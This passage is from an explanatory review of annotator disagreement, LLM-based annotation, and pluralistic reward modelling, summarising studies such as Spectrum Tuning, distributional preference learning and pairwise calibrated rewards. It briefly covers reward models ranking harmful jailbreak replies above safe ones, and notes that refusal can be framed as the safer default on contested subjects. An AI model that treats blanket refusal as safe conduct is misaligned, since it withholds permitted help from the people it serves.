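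The 60 set-ups varied the type of reasoning, the model size, whether the prompt included examples, and whether the distribution came from percentages the model stated or from repeated sampling of its answers. Stated percentages were closer to the annotators' distributions than repeated sampling in 92.5 per cent of comparisons on randomly chosen items and 98 per cent on contested ones, but sampling was better at predicting the majority label.

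On contested items, the reasoning models came closer to the crowd than the chat models in only 18 per cent of comparisons. Longer reasoning rarely helped them, but asking the chat models to reason step by step helped in 70 per cent of comparisons, so reasoning itself is probably not the problem. The researchers also read 40 cases. In 85 per cent of them, the reasoning models focused on the annotation guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat models took account of people's different backgrounds.

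The result on contested items should be read with care. Ni and colleagues chose items on which between a third and half of the annotators were in the minority, so always answering "50 per cent" would give an error of at most 16.7 percentage points. The table compares the best result from any prompted model with that of ModernBERT, a small model trained on thousands of items with human votes.

| Contested items | Best prompted model | ModernBERT |
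|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of replies | 18.0 | 9.4 |
| Hate speech | 17.0 | 24.6 |
| Positive emotions | 17.8 | 14.8 |
| Negative emotions | 15.9 | 15.3 |
| Ambiguous emotions | 15.6 | 13.8 |

On three of the five datasets, even the best prompted model did worse than the rule. The test therefore rewards caution as much as understanding of people. On the random items, the reasoning models came closer to the vote shares in 62 per cent of comparisons, but their uncertainty did not track human disagreement any better. The four smaller reasoning models had also learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output rather than from rewards of their own. The study is good evidence that such models are overconfident on divisive items, but weaker evidence that training with verifiable rewards makes them worse at recognizing such items.

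### Restoring the spread

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) aim to make a model's token probabilities usable as a distribution. They collected more than 90 tasks with varied answers, including opinion surveys, chatbot preferences and random numbers. Each training text contains a task description followed by a series of answers in random order, such as one person's replies to survey questions, and the loss is computed only on the answers.

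When the model predicts the first answer, it has only the description and the question, so it does best by matching its probabilities to the distribution of answers in the population. For later answers, it can use the earlier ones to narrow its prediction to the person answering. The winners of the LeWiDi competition used this kind of training as their first stage.

The researchers further trained pretrained models, which had learned only to predict text, and tested them on seven datasets left out of that training. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the true distribution, where 0 is a perfect match. The first three rows cover questions from international opinion surveys.

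| Model | Pretrained | Chat version | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Average, all models and datasets | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

Most of the difference is between the chat versions and the other two. Spectrum Tuning clearly improved on the pretrained model in 10 of 21 comparisons and was clearly worse in one. The tuned models also put over 90 per cent of their probability on permitted answers, while the pretrained models put only about half there. The divergence figures do not reflect this difference.

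The type of data mattered too. Training on tasks with varied answers gave an average divergence of 0.086, compared with 0.111 for the same amount of text, in the same format, about tasks with a single correct answer. Sorensen and colleagues suggest several reasons why ordinary chat training narrows a model's output, including too much training on questions with one right answer, but they do not test them. Their tuned models are small and generally less capable than the chat versions. Many companies don't release the pretrained models the method needs.

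### Results from 2026 models

Newer chat models still give poor distributions when researchers sample their answers. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 40 answers per model for each of 2,000 comments from GoEmotions. For GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models, the entropy of the model's answers correlated only weakly with the entropy of the annotators' answers (0.20 to 0.24). RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model trained on GoEmotions, reached 0.47, though it may have seen some of these comments in training, which could inflate its lead. The chat models did best on emotions with obvious vocabulary, such as gratitude and love, and worst on approval and realization, which depend more on context.

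Asking models to state percentages seems to work better. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each label. On news sentences that five people had judged as factual, opinionated or mixed, the models' probabilities diverged from the votes by 0.13 to 0.16. Treating each model's top answer as certain doubled the divergence. When a model gave "opinion" a higher probability, more annotators usually chose that label too, but this pattern did not hold for "mixed".

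In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models chose an "uncertain" option more often on questions where three annotators agreed less. But when GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 differed from an annotator, they most often took the opposite side. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested GPT-5.6 Terra on Arabic comments, and it labelled too many of them sexist.

### The case for substitution

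The obvious attraction of using a language model is its low cost. Inoshita and colleagues put the cost of 640,000 model responses at about $400, which per response is roughly a thousandth of the $0.60 paid for each explained human response in LiveNLI. A model can also judge every item in a collection, in many languages, even when a team can afford annotators for only a few hundred items.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, go further by questioning whether careful human labels deserve priority. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three researchers labelled texts under the same written rules as a group of online workers and 13 language models. The models ranged from Mistral 7B (2024) to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 (2026).

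In the seven studies where the three researchers agreed most, their average agreement with each other was 0.61 on a chance-corrected scale. Every model except Mistral 7B had an agreement with the researchers of between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven studies, the researchers' agreement with each other was 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. The online workers agreed with the researchers less than the models did.

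The models also disagreed with each other more on texts that divided the researchers. Disagreement was measured as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes. It averaged about 0.08 on texts where the researchers were unanimous and 0.25 where they split. An 11–2 vote among the 13 models would score close to 0.25. When the researchers wrote clearer rules for one study, their own agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and their agreement with most of the newer models rose too.

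This supports using models to apply a written rule and to find texts where the rule is unclear. It is weaker evidence for using them in descriptive tasks, in which people give their own opinions. Three doctoral students in political science are not a sample of the public, and a text that divides both people and models can divide them in different proportions.

### What people still have to supply

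A model's uncertainty may mean that people disagree, or only that the model can't predict which answer they would all give. Suppose a model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.7 for each of 100 comments, and one person judges each comment. If about 70 of the judgements are "offensive", the model is right on average. But this could happen whether people are split 70–30 over every comment or all agree that 70 of the comments are offensive and the other 30 harmless.

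Having a second person judge each comment would distinguish these cases. Two people would agree 58 per cent of the time in the first case (0.7² + 0.3²) and always in the second. With 100 comments, the standard error of the agreement rate would be about five percentage points, so 200 judgements are enough for this basic check. Checking the predicted split for a particular comment takes far more judgements of that comment, since even a hundred leave a standard error of about five points.

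If the team needs only an average over many items, it can use a small human sample to correct the model:

corrected average = model's average on all items + average of (human answer − model's estimate) on a random sample

Suppose a model's estimates of offensiveness average 30 per cent over 10,000 comments. On a random sample of 200 of those comments, the model's estimates average 31 per cent and people's ratings average 24 per cent. The corrected figure is 30 + (24 − 31) = 23 per cent. With a better model, the differences between its estimates and people's ratings are smaller, so the same human sample gives a more precise result.

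Wang and Li used a version of this method to estimate differences between groups of texts, such as how much more often partisan news outlets print opinion than centrist ones. They compared each estimate with the estimate from all the human labels, after reducing those labels to one per text. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for Qwen3-32B's stated probabilities.

| Data | Human sample | Human sample alone | Model alone | Both |
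|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion in news | 500 judgements of 100 sentences | 12.35 | 16.80 | 11.30 |
| Hate speech | 300 comments | 5.23 | 3.84 | 4.78 |
| Types of protest | 450 events | 5.19 | 4.06 | 4.30 |

The model alone was the best choice on two datasets and the worst on the third. Without human labels, a team couldn't have known which result to expect on its data. The combined method beat the human sample alone for all three models on all three datasets. With Claude Sonnet 5, it reduced the error for news to 10.42. Because error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, a human-only estimate would need roughly 700 judgements instead of 500 to match that. This saving is useful, but much smaller than the saving from replacing the annotators.

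The sample of texts that people label has to be random. Nakamura and colleagues recommend starting with a small random sample and then sending people the texts on which models disagree, which is an efficient way to find unclear rules. Reviewing only those texts would miss mistakes that all the models share. The annotators also need to come from the population whose opinions the team wants to estimate, with enough people from each group it will report separately.

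## Training experiments with chatbot preferences

Developers usually train chatbots on preference comparisons in two steps. First, they use annotators' choices between replies to train a reward model that scores replies. Then they train the chatbot further to make it more likely to write replies that score highly.

### From comparisons to one score

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If replies A and B have the scores r_A and r_B, then:

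P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each reply a 0.5 probability of being preferred. For each comparison, the training loss is −ln σ(score of the chosen reply − score of the rejected one). If 60 of 100 annotators prefer A and training uses all their judgements, the average loss is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) is 0.6, which corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Training on the majority label alone would push the predicted probability for A towards 1, as it does with other classifiers.

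Even a gap of 0.41 can almost eliminate B from the chatbot's output. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result of the chatbot's training, in which each reply's new probability is proportional to:

old probability × e^(β × score)

The number β sets how strongly the scores change the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot was at first equally likely to write A or B. With β = 1, it ends up writing A 1.5 times as often as B, matching the 60–40 split. With β = 10, it writes A about 58 times as often (1.5¹⁰), or 98 per cent of the time. Keeping every judgement in the reward model's training data therefore doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will keep giving the minority's preferred reply.

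### Two crowds with the same score gap

The gap of 0.41 could come from two very different crowds. In one, everybody finds the replies almost equally good and would choose A six times out of ten. In the other, 60 people firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B. The table lists questions that would distinguish these hypothetical crowds.

| Extra question | Nearly indifferent crowd | Two firm camps |
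|---|---|---|
| Which reply do you prefer, asked again later? | 52% repeat their choice | 100% repeat their choice |
| Is your choice slightly or much better? | Slightly | Much |
| How good is each reply, from 1 to 5? | Similar scores for both | High for one, low for the other |

Besides repeating the question, researchers need some measure of how strong a preference is, such as PRISM's scores, because people can also be consistent about a slight preference.

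### Hidden context and Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In its main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model's input doesn't include users' income, so the model learns to score replies about the grant lower.

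Suppose 80 per cent of users have high incomes and lose one point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the others gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant produces an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But each comparison counts the same whether the person gains 20 points or loses one, and 80 per cent of comparisons go against mentioning the grant, so its score is 1.39 lower than the alternative's.

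With more than two replies, the scores follow a voting rule called Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other replies. The link comes from the gradient of the loss, which is again the prediction minus the vote share. For r_A and one pair, that is σ(r_A − r_B) − P(A preferred to B). Training settles when these differences cancel out across all the replies compared with A:

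average share who prefer A = average of σ(r_A − score of the other reply)

The right-hand side rises with r_A, so a reply with a higher Borda count gets a higher score. The result assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often and that the model can give each reply any score.

This differs from a majority vote. For example, sixty people might rank three replies A, B, C, while forty rank them B, C, A.

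| Reply | Share who prefer it to each of the others | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 0.2 | 0 |

B gets the highest score although 60 people prefer A to B. The scores imply that 58 per cent prefer B to A, when only 40 per cent do. If the developers first reduce each comparison to its majority label, A wins both of its comparisons and comes first. Keeping all the judgements can therefore change which reply the chatbot learns to give.

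Siththaranjan and his co-authors point out that Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If A's 60 supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

They also prove that comparisons alone aren't always enough to identify the reply with the highest average benefit, however many people take part. A ranking based on comparisons is correct if people's differences from the average follow the same pattern for every reply, but the Pell Grant breaks that condition because it matters enormously to a few people. Ranking by average benefit is also risky because it gives great influence to people with extreme preferences.

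### Predicting a spread of scores

In distributional preference learning, the model predicts a range of possible scores for each reply. One version predicts a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation s:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The other version divides the scale into fixed steps and predicts a probability for each, so it can represent two separate peaks.

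Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both on data from the AI company Anthropic. In half the comparisons, annotators had chosen the more helpful reply, and in the other half the less harmful one. The researchers mixed the two halves without labelling which was which. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from the replies and not from hidden context. For the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the mixture, which reflects the missing information about which criterion the annotators had used.

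They also tested the scores on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 25 per cent of these prompts. The version with fixed steps did worse, at 32 per cent, when replies were ranked by its average scores. When the researchers instead ranked replies by the bottom 1 per cent of each predicted distribution, the rate fell to 13 per cent. Ranking this way penalizes replies that are good by one standard and terrible by the other. The experiment shows that a spread of scores can be useful, but the hidden context was a known difference in instructions, not a difference of opinion among people.

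### What comparisons cannot identify

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show why the predicted spreads are hard to interpret. The split predicted by the bell-curve formula stays the same if you add the same number to every mean, or multiply every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. For example, the formula gives a 60–40 split both for means 0.36 apart with standard deviations of 1 and for means 3.6 apart with standard deviations of 10. Nobody can tell from the comparisons which is right, so a predicted standard deviation of 10 does not by itself mean that people strongly disagree.

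Neither change alters r² or the ranking by the bottom 1 per cent, but the problem matters when developers compare spreads between models or treat a particular value as a sign of serious disagreement.

The remedy is to ask two further questions about each reply, namely whether it clears a low bar for quality and whether it clears a high one. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the two bars, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the shares of people who say yes. Then:

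s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s × z₁

The bars can be set at 0 and 1. If 69 per cent of people say a reply clears the low bar and 31 per cent say it clears the high one, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is −0.5, so the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares for a second reply are 98 and 2 per cent, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is only 0.24, because people agree far more closely that this reply is mediocre.

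Fang and colleagues report that their method beat the alternatives on four preference datasets, both in modelling rewards and in training chatbots. But those datasets had no answers to the two extra questions, so the researchers generated them with other reward models and with language models acting as judges. They show mathematically what could be learned from people's answers, but didn't collect any for the experiments. A bell curve also has only one peak, so even a correct standard deviation can't distinguish two groups with firm opposing views from opinions spread evenly around the middle.

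### Why annotators prefer different replies

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets whose makers had previously released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies and could call them tied or say that one was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between an annotator's scores for two replies as a preference. They released the individual judgements as MultiPref-Disagreements and HelpSteer2-Disagreements.

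Annotators preferred different replies in 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can have several causes. The table shows the most general categories.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
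|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

One user asked what "Schrödinger's cat" meant. One of the two replies mentioned the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics and the other was simpler, so a physics student and a casual reader could reasonably choose differently. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference, not mistakes. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the causes from the replies without asking the annotators. The LiveNLI explanations showed how often such inferences can be wrong.

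They then trained reward models based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. A model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores rated the two replies 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when they agreed on a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite replies, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for an agreed winner than for a tie.

The next table shows how often different models picked the reply an annotator preferred and how well they recognized pairs of replies that strongly divided annotators. Random guessing would score 0.5 on the second test.

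| Reward model | Preferred reply, MultiPref | Preferred reply, HelpSteer2 | Divided pairs, MultiPref | Divided pairs, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, majority labels | 66.3% | 68.3% | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| One score, all judgements | 64.8% | 67.8% | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Bell curve, choices only | 53.3% | 57.4% | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Bell curve, choices with ties and strength | 66.4% | 68.4% | 0.615 | 0.582 |
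| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | – | 65.9% | – | 0.648 |

Training on all the judgements did not help a single-score model recognize pairs of replies on which people disagreed. The model gives each reply only one score, so a small gap between two scores can mean either that people are split or that they agree the replies are equally good.

The better bell-curve model learned from ties and from the labels "slightly" and "significantly". It counted a difference of less than 0.5 as a tie and one of at least 1.5 as a significant preference. These cutoffs fix the scale, which plain comparisons leave open, because doubling all the means and spreads would turn some ties into preferences. The researchers also changed other parts of the model, so they can't attribute the whole improvement to the extra labels. The best result, 0.648, is modest and similar to what AraBERT achieved on contested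 Arabic comments.

Language models that judge chatbots had the same weakness. With a widely used judging prompt, the judge picked a clear winner in 73 per cent of the MultiPref pairs on which people agreed and 74 per cent of those on which they differed. If one reply complied with a request and the other refused, the judge usually favoured the one that complied. A chatbot with a cautious policy may therefore score lower on questions where many people would support that policy. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing such questions from general tests of ability.

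### Scores with several peaks

A newer design makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) starts with random numbers and removes noise in steps, guided by the request and reply, until it reaches a set of scores. Each random start can lead to different scores, so 32 runs produce a distribution that may have several peaks.

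The researchers compared its output with the ratings in HelpSteer2-Disagreements. The table also shows the errors from predicting the same overall distribution of ratings for every reply.

| Quality and measure | Diffusion model | Same distribution for every reply |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Wasserstein distance | 0.804 | 1.030 |
| Helpfulness, Manhattan distance | 0.907 | 1.012 |
| Correctness, Wasserstein distance | 0.846 | 1.019 |
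| Correctness, Manhattan distance | 1.006 | 0.994 |

For helpfulness, about 45 of every 100 ratings predicted by the diffusion model would have to change to match people's ratings, compared with 51 for the fixed distribution. For correctness, the diffusion model's errors tended to be smaller, but it was no better at predicting the exact ratings.

Its helpfulness scores had separate peaks for 38 per cent of replies whose human ratings were at most one point apart, and for 63 per cent of those with both low and high ratings. The peaks are therefore some evidence of disagreement, but they also appear for many replies on which people nearly agree. Each reply had three to five human ratings, so gaps between them can also arise by chance. The comparison didn't include a model that predicts a separate bell curve for each reply, so it doesn't show that the improvement came from allowing several peaks.

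In one test of helpfulness, the model's choices between two replies were correct 81 per cent of the time, and 88 per cent once Wang and colleagues set aside the 30 per cent of cases with the most uncertain scores. A chatbot trained with the model scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for two chatbots, each trained with a single-score model. MT-Bench measures general conversation quality, so these results don't show whether the chatbot serves people with different preferences better.

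### Several reward models instead of one

Developers can also train a small group of reward models, each with its own fixed ranking of the replies. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls such a group pairwise calibrated if, for any two replies, the share of models that rank the first one higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. Some models can count more than others toward that share.

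If annotators split 60–40 in favor of A, a single model that always picks A has a squared error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If two of three equally weighted models pick A, the error is (0.667 − 0.6)² = 0.004. When each of k models copies one randomly chosen annotator, the standard error formula gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of annotators who prefer A. This is never more than 1/(4k), so 25 models are enough to keep the expected error to 0.01, however many annotators there are.

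Matching the vote shares doesn't reveal the groups behind them. If half of a crowd ranks three replies A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, the vote on every pair splits 50–50. The same happens in a second crowd where all six possible rankings are equally common. But nobody in the first crowd likes B best, while a third of the second crowd does. To tell these crowds apart, researchers would have to ask people to rank all three replies or pick the best one.

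The researchers trained their models one at a time, each on the error left by the previous ones. On MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and one other dataset, groups of two to four models matched the vote shares on new requests better than any single model with firm preferences could. The judgements in PersonalLLM came from reward models rather than people.

This comparison is a weak test. A Bradley–Terry model with a gap of 0.41 also predicts a 60–40 split, and Halpern and colleagues did not compare their groups with such predictions. The advantage of a group is that developers can train a separate chatbot on each reward model, so that the minority's preference shapes some of the replies instead of only reducing a score. The researchers tested the reward models but did not train those chatbots.

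### Keeping all the ratings when training a chatbot

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained chatbots on the same ratings combined in different ways. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five replies to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The replies came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes given an instruction such as to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. The study collected 27,375 ratings of 1,761 replies. About three people rated each reply, and they disagreed in 85 per cent of cases.

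Men had 18 per cent lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27 per cent higher odds than liberals of rating a reply as more emotionally aware, and Black participants had 44 per cent higher odds than White participants. The paper describes these figures as percentage differences in the ratings themselves, which makes the gaps sound larger than they are.

The researchers trained seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters using direct preference optimization. This method applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the chatbot itself, with no separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then rated the toxicity of the trained models' replies from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in toxicity after training.

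| Training ratings for each reply | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Majority label | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about one and a half times as much as using the majority label. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But keeping all the ratings also made the training set about three times as large (5,475 ratings instead of 1,761). The unanimous set had only about 260 replies, if toxicity ratings followed the overall pattern. Some of the differences may therefore be due to the amount of data.

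The average is the more informative comparison, because it covers the same replies as the majority label, yet training on it worked nearly as well as training on all the ratings. An average uses everyone's answer but discards the disagreement. With three people and five possible answers, there is often no majority, and the researchers then broke the tie at random. The results therefore support using every rating more clearly than they support keeping the ratings separate.

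The number of points on the scale mattered less. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging the original answers, and dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version. The comparison therefore measures the effect of discarding detail, not how people would answer a form with fewer options.

The researchers also trained models on ratings from one group at a time. Training on women's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.035 more than training on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046. These differences are small compared with the effect of how the ratings were combined.

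GPT-4o-mini scored toxicity and emotional awareness in all these tests. Its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85 per cent of the time on 50 replies, but the raters had disagreed about most replies. Using one score as the outcome brings back the single correct label that the training data had avoided. Training on the ratings of a group that often disagrees with GPT-4o-mini's scores may produce a model that scores worse but suits that group better. Lower toxicity also doesn't mean that a model reflects the range of human opinion, since a chatbot that politely refused every request would have very low toxicity.

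### Choosing one reply

Sometimes people who prefer different replies would accept the same one. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians marked replies to 107 prompts as acceptable or not. Three people judged the same three replies to each prompt, and for 79 per cent of prompts, at least two of the replies were each accepted by two or more people. One of the paper's examples is the year of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, while Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. A reply can give both dates and explain the difference.

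The 79 per cent figure is weaker evidence of distinct cultural views than it seems. People accepted 65 per cent of replies. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would have had two or more replies with majority support. The result still shows that asking for a single favourite hides how many other replies people would accept.

A compromise isn't always possible. For example, a reply can't be both brief and detailed. Halpern and colleagues suggest several ways to use a group of chatbots with different preferences. The system can show several replies, combine them into one, choose the chatbot that fits what the user has asked for, or pick a chatbot at random according to the chatbots' weights. Random choice preserves variety over many conversations, but each user still sees only one reply. On highly contested subjects, the researchers consider a neutral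 answer or a refusal safer than a reply that mirrors public opinion.

If the chatbot knows nothing about the user and must give one reply, its developers have to decide whose preferences count and how much. In the example with three replies, A is the favourite of 60 people and the last choice of the other 40, while B is nobody's last choice. A majority vote selects A. Borda count selects B, though *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes a classic objection that this rule can favour bland options over distinctive ones. If A would seriously harm the 40 people who oppose it, as advice that leaves out the Pell Grant would harm low-income students, the developers may decide that the minority's objection should outweigh the majority's preference.
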